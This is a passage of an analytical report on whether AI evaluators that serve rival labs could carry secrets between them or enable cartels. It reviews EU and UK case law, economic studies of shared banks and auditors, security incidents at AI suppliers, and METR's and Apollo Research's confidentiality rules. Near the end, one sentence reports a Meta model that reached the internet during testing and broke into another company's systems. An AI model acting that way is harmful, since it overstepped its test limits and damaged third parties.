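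In *Tesco Stores Limited v Office of Fair Trading* (2012), the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal explained two further rules that make such cases easier to prove. A disclosure can count even if it goes only one way, provided the recipient asked for it or accepted it. And if competitors have exchanged information and remain in the market, the court presumes that they took it into account unless they prove otherwise. Depending on the market, a single meeting can be enough.

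Some restrictions are unlawful "by object", meaning they are harmful enough by nature that nobody has to prove their effects. Telling a competitor about future prices is the standard example. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the Court of Justice held that exchanging planned loan margins could fall into this category even without a wider cartel.

A firm can still escape liability under Article 101(3) if it proves that the arrangement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A safer product is arguably a better one, so this exception might help an evaluator more than American law, under which the engineers' safety argument failed in 1978. The evaluator would still have to show why the labs' secrets had to be shared with their rivals.

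### A consultancy that helped to run a cartel

AC-Treuhand was a Zurich consultancy that managed trade associations and compiled market statistics. Its clients included makers of heat stabilisers, additives that stop plastics breaking down when heated. From 1993 to 2000 the makers fixed prices, shared out sales quotas and customers, and exchanged sensitive information. AC-Treuhand organised and attended meetings, supplied sales data, offered to mediate when tensions arose and encouraged the makers to compromise. It also offered to audit clients' figures at their premises. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two cartels.

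The consultancy argued that it could not have joined a cartel in a market where it sold nothing. It said the essence of a cartel is that members limit their commercial freedom, and that it had not limited its own. Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* reports that the court's adviser agreed and recommended that the judges rule for the consultancy.

In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 101 covers anyone who contributes to a restriction of competition, whatever market they work in. Otherwise, cartels could safely hire outsiders to run them. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy, had separate service contracts with the manufacturers in the cartels, but it knew that the purpose of its services was to help the cartels work.

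To hold a firm liable for the whole of such an infringement, the Commission must show that the firm meant to contribute to the participants' common aims, and that it either knew what the others were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The consultancy complained that no EU court had ruled on a case like its own when it did the work. The court replied that a professional firm should have taken legal advice, and that the Commission had treated a consultancy as a cartel participant as early as 1980.

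Kim, Levitt and De Stefano (2015) suggest that the ruling may apply to any type of intermediary. That seems legally right, but most evaluators do nothing like what AC-Treuhand did. It collected confidential data from competitors, but it also actively helped to negotiate and monitor the cartels, and the court relied on that help. An evaluator that tests two labs' models and reports to each separately does not contribute to a common aim. One that checks whether the labs are keeping a promise to each other faces more legal risk if the promise is unlawful.

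The amount of the fine also matters to evaluators that work for free. AC-Treuhand wanted its fine to be based on its fees, but the court allowed the Commission to set a lump sum because the fees did not reflect the economic importance of the cartels. METR therefore could not assume that refusing payment would reduce a fine to zero. It might argue that it falls outside Article 101 because it is not an "undertaking", the EU term for a body engaged in economic activity. The free tokens it accepts would complicate that argument, which would not protect the labs even if it succeeded.

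### When a client answers for its contractor

In *VM Remonts* (2016), Latvia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a company is liable for what a contractor does without its permission or knowledge. The Latvian competition authority had fined three companies that bid to supply food to kindergartens. According to Mondaq's *EU cartel and horizontal developments over the summer*, the companies had used the same advisers, who coordinated the prices in the bids. A Latvian court had cleared one of the companies, PK, because it had not taken part in the scheme.

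A company is liable for its employees' conduct because they are part of the same undertaking. The court held that an independent contractor is normally a separate one. It rejected its adviser's proposal for a stricter rule, as Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, explains. The client is liable in three situations, which Global Compliance News (2016) sets out:

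- The contractor was acting under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew of the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to contribute to them by its own conduct.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen the anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The court explained that a client meets the second condition if it intends the contractor to pass its sensitive information to competitors, or even tacitly consents to this, but not if the contractor uses the information in competitors' bids without telling the client. A lab whose evaluator secretly leaked its release date would therefore usually be a victim rather than a participant.

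Sanchez-Graells finds the last of the three conditions the least satisfactory, and it is also the hardest to apply to evaluators. Any lab can foresee that an organisation with several clients might leak their information. That cannot be enough for liability, because hiring a shared supplier would then always be legally risky. A court would probably look for a more specific warning, such as an earlier leak that the lab had ignored.

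Direction and control could become an issue for evaluators who work inside a lab. *Liability for Anti-Competitive Conduct* (2018) describes a truly independent contractor as one that has its own legal personality, bears its own financial risks and acts in its own name. METR's staff at Anthropic would probably count as independent, because they belong to a separate organisation that publishes under its own name, but a contractor whose daily work the lab directed might not.

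### A message that some recipients may not have read

In *Eturas* (2016), the intermediary was a Lithuanian company that ran an online booking system for competing travel agencies. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. On 25 August 2009, the company's director emailed at least one agency, asking it to vote on reducing online discounts. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the administrator used the system's internal mail to announce a maximum discount of 3%. The cap took effect at 2 pm. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

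The Lithuanian authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice. None had objected, and each could assume that the others would apply the cap too. Some agencies said they had never read the message, and some had sold nothing through the system during the period.

The Court of Justice held that sending a message does not by itself prove that the recipient knew its contents, because companies accused of breaking competition law are presumed innocent. Other evidence may justify presuming that an agency knew, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show that it did not. If it did know, a court may presume that it took part, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the plan to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as discounts that regularly exceeded the cap. An agency could not know who else had received the message, so a clear objection to the administrator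 could be enough to distance itself.

This is very different from the American cases in which plaintiffs failed because competitors had merely signed similar contracts with the same supplier. An agency could become a participant by reading a message, saying nothing and letting the software apply the cap. If an evaluator used a shared portal to tell all its clients that it expected them to hold back a certain kind of model until the summer, a lab that disagreed should object in writing and keep to its own schedule.

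### The British test

Britain's courts have dealt more directly with a supplier that carries information between competitors. In *Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd v OFT* (2006), the Court of Appeal decided two cases together, one about football shirts and one about toys. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's competition authority, had fined the companies.

The shirt case arose before the Euro 2000 football tournament. JJB, a dominant sports retailer, had been pressing the manufacturer Umbro to do something about Sports Soccer's discounts on England shirts. An Umbro executive asked JJB about its plans and learned that it would keep to the usual high-street price unless others discounted. He then assured Sports Soccer that other retailers would not discount, and hinted that its supplies might suffer if it refused to raise its price. Sports Soccer agreed to raise its price if the others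 held theirs. Umbro then told JJB that Sports Soccer had agreed.

In the toy case, Hasbro wanted shops to charge its recommended prices for Action Man and games such as Monopoly. Argos and Littlewoods, the two main catalogue retailers, each feared that the other would undercut it, and neither could easily change a price once its catalogue was out. Hasbro's account managers told each retailer what to expect from the other. The OFT had no evidence of direct contact between the two retailers, but their catalogue prices for these products converged. After a first appeal, Argos faced a penalty of £15 million and Littlewoods one of £4.5 million. Hasbro had devised the scheme but paid nothing because it had given the OFT the evidence.

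The Court of Appeal upheld both findings of liability. It held that A, B and C are all parties to a concerted practice if:

1. Competitor A discloses its future pricing intentions to supplier B, and the circumstances show that A intended B to influence the market by passing them to other competitors.
2. B passes them to C, and the circumstances show that C knew how B had obtained them.
3. C uses the information in deciding its own prices.

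The case is stronger if C sends its own plans back through B, but this is not essential. A lower tribunal had proposed a broader test that would make A liable if it was reasonably foreseeable that B would use the information in this way. The Court of Appeal thought this test might go too far, but did not need to decide.

The judges also said that even if JJB and Sports Soccer had each made only a separate arrangement with Umbro, the two arrangements could be as serious as one between all three companies, because each retailer knew about the other's arrangement and the arrangements depended on each other. An American court would treat the same facts as evidence of a rim, but the British judges thought it mattered less whether a rim formally existed.

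*Tesco* shows how hard the test can be to meet. The OFT fined the supermarket £10.4 million for allegedly exchanging plans for cheese prices with rivals through shared suppliers in 2002 and 2003. The Competition Appeal Tribunal considered each chain of communication separately and upheld only three of the findings, all from 2002. Tesco then settled for a reduced penalty, according to Just Food's *Tesco pays reduced fine to settle OFT cartel probe*.

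One of the failed allegations concerned an email of 4 November 2002, in which the supplier Dairy Crest told Tesco about Asda's plans. The tribunal could see no legitimate reason for Asda to have told Dairy Crest about them. But the OFT had no evidence of how Asda had passed on the information, or that the people who passed it on expected it to reach Tesco.

The next day another supplier, McLelland, told Sainsbury's that Tesco would match Asda's new prices for the cheapest cheddar. The tribunal upheld this allegation. McLelland did not supply Tesco with that cheese, so it had no business reason to know Tesco's plans for it. Tesco's buyer had also recently received a rival's plans through McLelland and had sent Tesco's own plans to a rival through Dairy Crest. The tribunal inferred that she expected McLelland to pass on what she told it.

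The tribunal distinguished suspecting that a supplier might pass on the information from foreseeing that it would. Like the Court of Appeal, it left open whether anything less than intention or actual foresight could be enough. Under the later *VM Remonts* ruling, reasonable foresight is enough when combined with a willingness to take the risk. British courts still normally follow EU competition rulings from before 2021, so a lab should not rely on the narrower test.

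### Two labs and an evaluator

Suppose labs A and C both use evaluator B. B needs to book staff for the tests, so in January A tells B that it plans to release a model in April. An employee of B mentions the date to C, which postpones its own launch to avoid a clash.

C has received and used the plans of its rival, A, but this does not meet the first step of the British test, because A had an ordinary reason to tell B and did not expect B to tell anyone else. A has a claim against B for breach of confidence, and nobody has shown a concerted practice between the labs.

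Suppose A also says it is willing to wait until July if C does the same. B tells C this. C understands that A wanted it to know, and moves its launch to July. All the steps are present even if C never replies, because the law presumes that C took the information into account. C could try to rebut the presumption with a document showing that it had already chosen July for technical reasons.

The case is harder if A makes no such offer but B's staff have begun telling A when C's models are due. If A keeps sharing its own dates without objecting, a court could infer that A knew B was passing them to C. Argos lost on similar reasoning. Its buyer said he was disappointed that Hasbro had passed on Argos's plans, but the judges thought he must have realised that a supplier who told him about other retailers was also telling them about Argos.

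The British cases were about prices, and a court might require more evidence of harm if the information passed on were a release date. But a release date can reveal a good deal about a lab's strategy, and a lab that knows no rival model is coming until July has less reason to cut its prices in April.

### The 2023 guidelines

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply these rulings to exchanges of information. The guidelines bind the Commission in its own decisions but not the courts. Their examples of information whose exchange can be unlawful by object include future prices, production capacity, commercial strategy and product characteristics that matter to consumers. The last category could well cover the capabilities of an unreleased AI model, so labs may be at risk even if they exchange no information about prices.

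The guidelines state that competitors can exchange information through a shared supplier, a platform or an algorithm. They follow *VM Remonts* on the sender's liability and *AC-Treuhand* on the third party's liability.

The Commission suggests safeguards such as a "clean team", a small group within a company that takes no part in its day-to-day commercial business and follows strict confidentiality rules. An independent trustee can also hold the information. In a data pool, each participant should normally see only its own data and the combined results. These measures suit cases where an evaluator shares findings about several labs with one of them. A clean team might include a lab's security staff but not the managers who choose launch dates. A small lab may have difficulty finding people who understand the results and have no influence on the product.

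Combining the results also gives less protection when there are few labs, as with Agri Stats' two-company averages.

### The EU code and a duty to hire an evaluator

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The Act does not itself require outside evaluators. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply, and its safety chapter goes further than the Act.

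Signatories promise to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. A lab need not use external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. If it cannot find one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

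To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, technical skill and suitable information security. An evaluator that needs commercially confidential information must also have agreed to protect it. The code does not prevent an evaluator from working for competing labs, and a ban would be hard to apply because so few organisations are qualified.

A duty to hire an evaluator would give each lab an independent reason to sign a contract and share secrets, so a court could infer little from the labs' choice of the same organisation. Under the British test, the duty would also explain why lab A told evaluator B about its plans.

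The code would not excuse B for telling C. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that firms escape liability for anti-competitive conduct if national law requires that conduct or leaves them no room to compete. If they still have a choice, Article 101 applies. The code requires testing, which an evaluator can do without telling one lab anything about another, and its confidentiality condition weighs against such disclosure.

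However, a duty could make it harder for a lab to leave an evaluator that leaks, especially if no other qualified organisation is available. *Eturas* suggests that the lab could stay and protect itself by objecting clearly to the evaluator, refusing further news about its rivals and continuing to make its own decisions.

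## Evidence on whether shared suppliers leak secrets

Court rulings are a poor guide to how often shared suppliers leak secrets, because courts hear about a supplier only when someone sues. Economists have studied the question among consultants, investment banks and auditors, which often serve several competitors at once. A few incidents have also occurred since 2025 at companies that work for rival AI labs.

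One client's secret can reach another through a shared supplier in four ways: the supplier deliberately passes it on, an employee talks carelessly, an outsider steals it, or the rival buys the supplier or hires its staff. Deliberately passing on secrets is the most likely to suggest an agreement among competitors, if they wanted or accepted this. Careless talk can also suggest one if the clients find out and keep confiding in the supplier. Theft does not, because the victim didn't agree to anything, and neither does a takeover that the other clients had no part in.

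### What a hub gains from a cartel

Members of a cartel have to settle on a price, check that everyone charges it and punish anyone who cheats. *Hub-and-Spoke Cartels* (Garrod, Harrington and Olczak, 2021) explains how a supplier can help. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) quotes two of the book's examples: a manufacturer's staff can see a shop's prices when they visit, and the manufacturer can delay or refuse deliveries to a shop that undercuts the agreed price.

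The hub's motive is less obvious. As the OECD's *Hub and Spoke Arrangements* (2019) points out, a manufacturer will probably sell less if shops stop competing with each other, and a shop will pay more if its suppliers stop competing. A speaker at the OECD's discussion therefore thought authorities should be cautious about such cases, but accepted that a hub might take part if it received a share of the monopoly profit.

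Saravia and Gilbert (2026), in *Analyzing Economic Incentives in "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracies*, add that the competitors can threaten to take their business away from the hub, which works only if there is another supplier they could use. As an example of shared profit, they cite a case about fibreglass insulation in which the plaintiffs alleged that Masco, a large contractor, had helped manufacturers raise their prices together, and that in return the manufacturers charged Masco's rivals more than they charged Masco. The case settled before trial.

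*Hub and Spoke Cartels* (Clark, Horstmann and Houde, 2024) studied an alleged cartel of bread makers and supermarkets in Canada and found that it made bread prices rise considerably faster.

A third-party evaluator would gain much less. METR relies on donations, and Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on its results, so neither would earn more if the labs raised their prices or delayed their models. Saravia and Gilbert argue that a software company with a fixed subscription fee has only a weak incentive to organise a cartel among its users. The company makes money by signing up more customers, and a customer would rather have software that helps it undercut a cartel. Both economists work for Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that supplies expert evidence in lawsuits of this kind, but their argument is sound, though limited.

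Models of cartels normally assume that the hub wants profit, but an evaluator may have other motives. It can't work without access to AI models, and a lab can expand or withdraw that access. Its staff may also believe that the labs should slow down, in which case they would welcome a joint delay even if it earned them nothing. Models of cartels are therefore a poor guide to how an organisation with a safety mission would behave. However, having a motive to carry messages between labs doesn't show that an evaluator would do it.

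Harrington also argues that a company that leaves a cartel run by its software supplier loses the software, so the more useful the software is, the higher the cartel price its users will accept. A valuable service gives each client an innocent reason to sign, but it also helps the supplier hold a cartel together. An evaluator would have some of the same power if a lab needed its approval to satisfy customers or regulators.

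Harrington also proposes a way to detect such a cartel from prices. If users of a pricing program have agreed to collude, their average prices should rise as more of their competitors adopt it, and otherwise stay the same. A similar test could check whether the labs launched models less often as more of them hired the same evaluator. The result would be weak evidence, though, because there are only half a dozen labs and they have many other reasons to delay a model.

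### A contractor that sells what it learns

A supplier can also profit from secrets without organising a cartel, by selling one client's methods to another. *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms* (Baccara, 2005) models this mathematically. In the model, many firms compete, and each decides how much to spend on developing technology that cuts its production costs. Each also needs a routine task done, such as accounting or IT. It can do the task itself or hire one of several identical contractors, but the contractor it hires learns its technology. The contractor can then sell that technology to other firms, and some of it may also leak by accident.

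The accidental leak limits what the contractor can charge. If the technology would add *G* to a firm's profit, and the firm has a probability *p* of getting it free through the leak, it will pay at most (1 − *p*) × *G*. For a technology worth $10 million and a 30% chance of a free copy, that comes to $7 million.

If contractors can't keep anything secret, *p* is 1 and nobody will pay. The firms may then split, with some developing technology and doing the task in-house while others hire contractors and develop nothing. If contractors are cheap enough, every firm hires one and nobody invests in technology. Baccara compares the split to the computer industry of the 1980s and early 1990s, when Apple kept its work in-house and PC makers outsourced heavily.

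If contractors have perfect control over what they learn, no firm buys technology from them either. A firm that had developed nothing would have to pay the contractor the technology's full value, so every firm prefers to develop its own.

A trade in secrets appears when the contractor's control over leaks is fairly good but not perfect. Baccara writes in the abstract that the trade needs a "low degree of control", but the formal result requires the accidental leak to be small. When the trade appears, all the firms that develop technology hire the same contractor. If two contractors knew the technology, they would compete to sell it until the price fell to zero and every firm had it. A single seller keeps the price up and sells to fewer firms, which is better for the firms that developed it.

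The AI evaluation business is also concentrated, but probably because few people have the skills. Baccara's result depends on each firm being so small that its own secrets add almost nothing to what the contractor already knows. A lab, by contrast, may have only four or five serious rivals, and its secrets would be valuable to all of them. The model also leaves out confidentiality agreements and courts.

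The model may better describe management consultants, the example Baccara had in mind. Consultants sell "best practices" drawn from their work with earlier clients, with the names removed. An evaluator does something similar when it finds a weakness in one lab's model and adds a test for it to the set it runs on other labs' models. Most labs would expect this and might want it. They would probably not want an evaluator to learn an efficient training method from one lab and recommend it to the next.

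In the model, contractors are willing to do the routine task at a loss to get the information, so a low price does not guarantee good behaviour. METR, which takes no payment, publishes much of what it learns, and there is no sign that it sells the rest.

Baccara also found that leaks have some benefits for the public. When contractors can't keep secrets, the industry's best technology is at its most advanced, although the fewest firms use it. A trade in secrets can also save firms from paying to invent the same thing twice.

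### Companies that avoid their rivals' bankers

A company that issues shares or bonds has to tell its investment bank a lot about its plans. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2008) found that large American companies rarely used the same bank as a close rival. In most years between 1975 and 2003, no more than 5% to 10% of banks handled share issues for two or more of the largest companies in any one industry. One chief executive told a banker, "If you talk to my competitors, you are no longer welcome here."

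Companies might avoid a rival's bank for reasons unrelated to secrets. The bank might be too busy with the rival's business to give them proper attention, or it might help the rival take them over. Asker and Ljungqvist ran three tests to separate these explanations. An earlier draft, *Sharing Underwriters with Rivals* (2005), reports a sample of 5,272 share issues and 12,453 bond issues.

Asker and Ljungqvist began with bank mergers, which can leave rival companies sharing a bank without having chosen to. They compared companies in this position with companies whose banks had merged without bringing rivals together, and with companies whose banks had not merged. Being put together with a rival raised the chance that a company would change banks by about 30 percentage points. The effect is large but rests on few events. Of 202 mergers, only 12 brought together banks with large share-issuing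 clients in the same industry, and 19 did so for bond issuers.

Mergers show that companies dislike sharing a bank with a rival, but not why. To find out, Asker and Ljungqvist looked at industries that the government had deregulated. Two electricity companies with separate regional monopolies have little reason to hide their plans from each other until the government lets them compete. Companies in the deregulated industries began to avoid their rivals' banks only when they had started to compete. If they had worried only that a shared bank would be too busy, deregulation should have made no difference.

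This fits a fear of leaks well. It doesn't completely rule out a fear of takeovers, because deregulation often sets off a wave of mergers in the industry, and a company might want its own banker for that reason.

The third test used companies that had left their banks. A bank that has just lost a client still knows a lot about that company, but no longer has the regular contact through which it might pass on another company's secrets. Other companies in the industry favored such banks, and were about 55% less likely to choose a bank for a share issue if it still worked for a rival.

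A company that leaves its bank takes a risk, because the bank then has less reason to protect the company's secrets. Asker and Ljungqvist think this helps banks keep their clients and charge them more, and they found that fees rose after deregulation. A lab that falls out with its evaluator would face the same risk, because the evaluator's staff would still remember what they had learned.

All three tests measure companies' fear of leaks, and none provides direct evidence of a leak. The companies may have been wrong about the danger, or they may have been right and prevented most leaks by being careful. Still, Asker and Ljungqvist (2010) report in the published version that companies' wish to avoid sharing a bank with rivals substantially affected how much they invested.

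Poberejsky (2024), in *Bank lending relations and downstream competition*, also used bank mergers, but studied loans and proposed a different explanation. Companies that shared a lender with their rivals had investment rates about 3 percentage points lower. Poberejsky argues that a bank that has lent to several competitors benefits when they compete less aggressively, so it steers them towards investing less, which it can do without passing secrets between them. Most evaluators have no financial stake in the labs they test, so this risk seems small for them, but it would grow if a firm both tested labs and invested in them.

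### Rivals that share an auditor

Auditing is a closer comparison to AI evaluation. An auditor examines a client's confidential records and then vouches for the client to outsiders. Public companies have to hire an auditor and have few to choose from. When Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young merged in 1989, the new firm had both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as clients. It gave up PepsiCo, apparently because Coca-Cola asked it to.

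*Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice* (Aobdia, 2015) found that rival companies were reluctant to use the same auditor, even though an auditor that knows an industry well should do a better job. Aobdia's doctoral dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, used mergers between large audit firms and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 to identify the cause. Andersen's clients all had to find a new auditor at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to who else was using it. The reluctance was stronger in concentrated industries, which is worrying for labs.

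Companies seem to worry more about sharing individual people with a rival than about sharing an organisation. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, by Kang, Lennox and Pandey, found that rivals were less likely to share the partner who leads their audits when a leak would have done them more harm, but they did not avoid sharing an audit office. When companies had little to hide, sharing a partner could bring lower fees and fewer accounting errors. If labs think the same way, many would accept an evaluator that also works for their competitors, as long as it gave them different staff. That could be difficult for METR to arrange, because only a small team there has the deepest access.

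The dissertation also reports evidence consistent with auditors transferring some information between clients. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, studied companies that hired an auditor a competitor had recently dismissed and found that their operating performance improved significantly afterwards. The auditor may have brought useful knowledge from the competitor, which is what the bankers' clients feared. But a company that changes its auditor may be changing its managers or strategy too, which could also explain the improvement.

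Tian, Yan and Zuo found that companies audited by the same local office of an audit firm cited each other's patents 6.6% more often than similar pairs of companies did. They controlled for how similar the companies' technology was, how near the companies were to each other, and whether they shared directors or shareholders. Sharing an audit firm but not a local office made much less difference.

Patents are public, so this does not show that an auditor revealed any secrets. The auditor may only have pointed a client to published inventions worth reading about. An evaluator could do the same for a lab by mentioning a rival's research paper. That would be hard to object to, but something the evaluator knew in confidence might influence the choice of paper.

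Takeovers are another test, because the buyer would like to know what the target's auditor knows. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, in *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), found that the same firm had audited both sides in nearly a quarter of takeovers of public companies. In those deals, buyers paid lower premiums and the stock market reacted better to their bids. The effects were larger when the same office had audited both sides. We would expect these results if auditors had given buyers information about the targets.

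Cai, Kim and colleagues, in *Common Auditors in M&A Transactions* (2016), found that the two companies' shareholders gained more in total when both companies used the same auditor. They thought a shared auditor reduced uncertainty for both companies. This explanation is more innocent, since companies whose accounts follow the same methods are easier to compare. The researchers in both studies had no access to the auditors' conversations, so they inferred what the auditors did from deal terms and share price movements.

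Some companies seem to seek out a supplier that has worked for the other side. *Hiring merger-counterparty's prior bank as M&A advisor* (2013) reports that buyers and targets in mergers both tended to hire the other's former bank as their adviser. The bank's knowledge of the other side is probably part of the reason.

The evidence that companies fear leaks is much stronger than the evidence that leaks happen. The best studies of this fear use events the companies did not choose, such as a merger between their banks, while most of the evidence for actual leaks comes from companies that chose their auditor or merger partner.

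### Theft and carelessness at AI suppliers

Rival labs share many suppliers besides evaluators. Mercor, for example, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. A lab's instructions to these workers can reveal what it wants its next model to do and what the current one does badly.

In spring 2026, attackers broke into Mercor, a supplier to several AI labs, after someone tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software. Mercor said thousands of other companies were also affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor. According to Wired, OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the attackers had obtained any of its training data. The breach put several labs' secrets at risk at once, but no lab appears to have used the stolen material.

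METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own at the end of August. The first began in March, when a researcher put an app written with AI on a personal server. A fault in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and got the key to METR's account with a model developer by asking an AI agent running there. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

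METR was slow to notice the theft, partly because its normal work uses so much computing power that a surge did not look strange. It also got the credits free, which helps it stay financially independent but made the theft harder to spot, because there was no bill and no spending limit.

The May incident came closer to the labs' secrets. Hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to unreleased models, looked for weaknesses in METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries from the internet. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some sensitive output of the kind METR gets from private models or hidden chains of thought.

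An independent researcher found the flaw and told METR, which fixed it and paid a reward. METR had earlier taken the service down when it learned of the hackers, but restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. After working with an outside security firm, METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. Release dates and training methods, which METR protects most strictly, do not seem to have been accessible.

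Evaluators can fail in ways that don't involve secrets. Willison (2026) quotes Meta blaming Irregular, an independent testing company, for a mistake that let one of its models reach the internet and break into another company's systems.

There is less evidence about careless talk, since people rarely report their own slips. The nearest example among AI suppliers concerns documents. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, another large supplier of training data, kept thousands of pages about its clients' projects in files that anyone with the link could open. Some were instructions that Google had marked confidential, and others were about xAI. Scale then stopped its staff from sharing files publicly. A rival lab could have read the files without Scale or any of the labs intending it.

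No one seems to have published evidence that an AI evaluator deliberately passed one lab's secrets to another. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would find it hard to detect. The calls and emails in the Apple case became public only because the government could demand them.

### When a rival buys the supplier

That month, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. The deal was a bigger worry for Scale's other clients, because several of them competed directly with Meta. Scale promised to protect their information.

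Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 but now intended to leave. Microsoft and xAI were also said to be pulling back. OpenAI stopped using Scale too, but said it had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data. OpenAI's departure is therefore weak evidence that it feared a leak. Google's planned departure is better evidence, and seems to closely resemble the behaviour of companies whose bank had merged with a rival's. In both cases, the clients reacted to the risk of a leak, and there was no sign that one had happened.

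Scale also tested models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI, now CAISSI) had chosen it as the first outside company approved to evaluate models. Meta's investment in Scale seems to be the closest any lab has come to buying an evaluator that its rivals might use, although Scale's main business was data.

OpenAI has bought two companies that do other kinds of testing. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.1 billion for Statsig, whose software lets companies try out new features on some of their users. Anthropic was a Statsig customer, and its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool that competes with OpenAI's Codex, listed Statsig as receiving data about the tool's reliability and usage. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software for finding security flaws in AI applications. Customers can run that software on their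 own computers, so Promptfoo need not see the results.

No lab appears to have bought an evaluator like METR or Apollo Research that tests competitors' unreleased models for dangerous behaviour. METR would be hard to buy because it is a non-profit and has no shares to sell. The owners of a commercial evaluator could sell it to a lab, and its other clients might learn of the sale too late to take their secrets back.

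A lab can learn what an evaluator's staff know by hiring them, without buying the evaluator. Few people can do this work, and they are the people labs want to hire. A similar dispute has already arisen between suppliers of training data. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had gone to work there. Scale said he had taken more than 100 confidential documents, including some about its strategies for particular customers. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets. Even if an employee returns documents, he still takes what he remembers about clients to his new job.

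## How evaluators keep one lab's information from another

An evaluator can't make its employees forget what a lab has told them, so it tries to limit how many of them learn each secret. Evaluators wrote most of their rules to prevent leaks. The rules make it less likely that news of one lab's plans will reach a rival and lead it to compete less hard. They do much less to stop an evaluator from carrying assurances between labs that want to reach an agreement, because each lab wants its rival to hear them.

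### METR's measures

METR described its measures in February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", meaning that only the people working on a project can see it. The levels apply to METR's access to unreleased models, its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. Each document and chat channel carries its level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember how sensitive it is. The software also stops them from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. These measures reduce leaks, but they would not prevent a manager with access to several silos from carrying a message between labs.

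When a lab gives METR an unreleased model, METR invents an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name. Someone who overhears them learns that a lab has a new model in testing, but not which lab. The codename doesn't prevent leaks by the researchers who know what it stands for, and they could tell a rival the most.

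At METR, only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can run the model or read transcripts of its output. For each evaluation, METR also makes a copy of its testing code that only those researchers can open, presumably because changes to the code could reveal what the model can do. These two measures are the most useful against the spread of information between labs, because a researcher testing one lab's model cannot look up a rival's results. They also make it harder to police a bargain between labs, because anyone checking that the labs kept to it would need to see both labs' results. But METR decides who has access, and it could assign the same person to both labs' evaluations.

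METR's staff may not use non-public information when commenting on a lab. If public information supports it, they may say that a lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one lab's model better than another's at a general task. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab has a model close to being able to do some task. Listeners could take such a remark as a report on every unreleased model METR's staff had seen. Read literally, the ban on using non-public information would also stop an employee from telling one lab that another is willing to delay a launch. Of the rules METR has published, this ban comes closest to preventing an evaluator from passing assurances between labs.

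The policy also lists easy mistakes. Staff might put a sensitive name in the title of a calendar event, which then appears on the screen outside a meeting room. They might bet on a public prediction market about something they know from their work, and a rival could learn from the change in the odds. If an employee says that METR is not testing new models from two labs but declines to answer about a third, the listener can guess that METR is testing the third lab's model. New employees practise handling awkward questions from a colleague.

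METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them, which can help it prevent similar leaks. The log could help either side in a lawsuit, because it might show that a disclosure was an accident METR dealt with at once, or that METR knew about a recurring problem and did little about it.

METR's limits on who can read each model's transcripts matter for competition as well as security. So do its periodic reviews of access, which can catch a researcher who has moved to another project but can still open files from the old one. Most of METR's access controls serve only security, by protecting it from hackers and limiting the damage a disloyal employee could do. These include phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices and software, encryption of some files, and automatic alerts that go to someone more senior if nobody resolves them within 12 hours.

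### Apollo Research's norms

Apollo Research published a shorter list of norms in November 2025. Its main rule on secrecy is "least privilege", which means giving sensitive information to as few people as practical. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it. If Apollo applies these rules strictly, they should reduce leaks between clients about as well as METR's silos do. Apollo's stated reason for the rules, however, is its worry that some of its research could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It invites clients concerned about their intellectual property to ask for details of its security programme.

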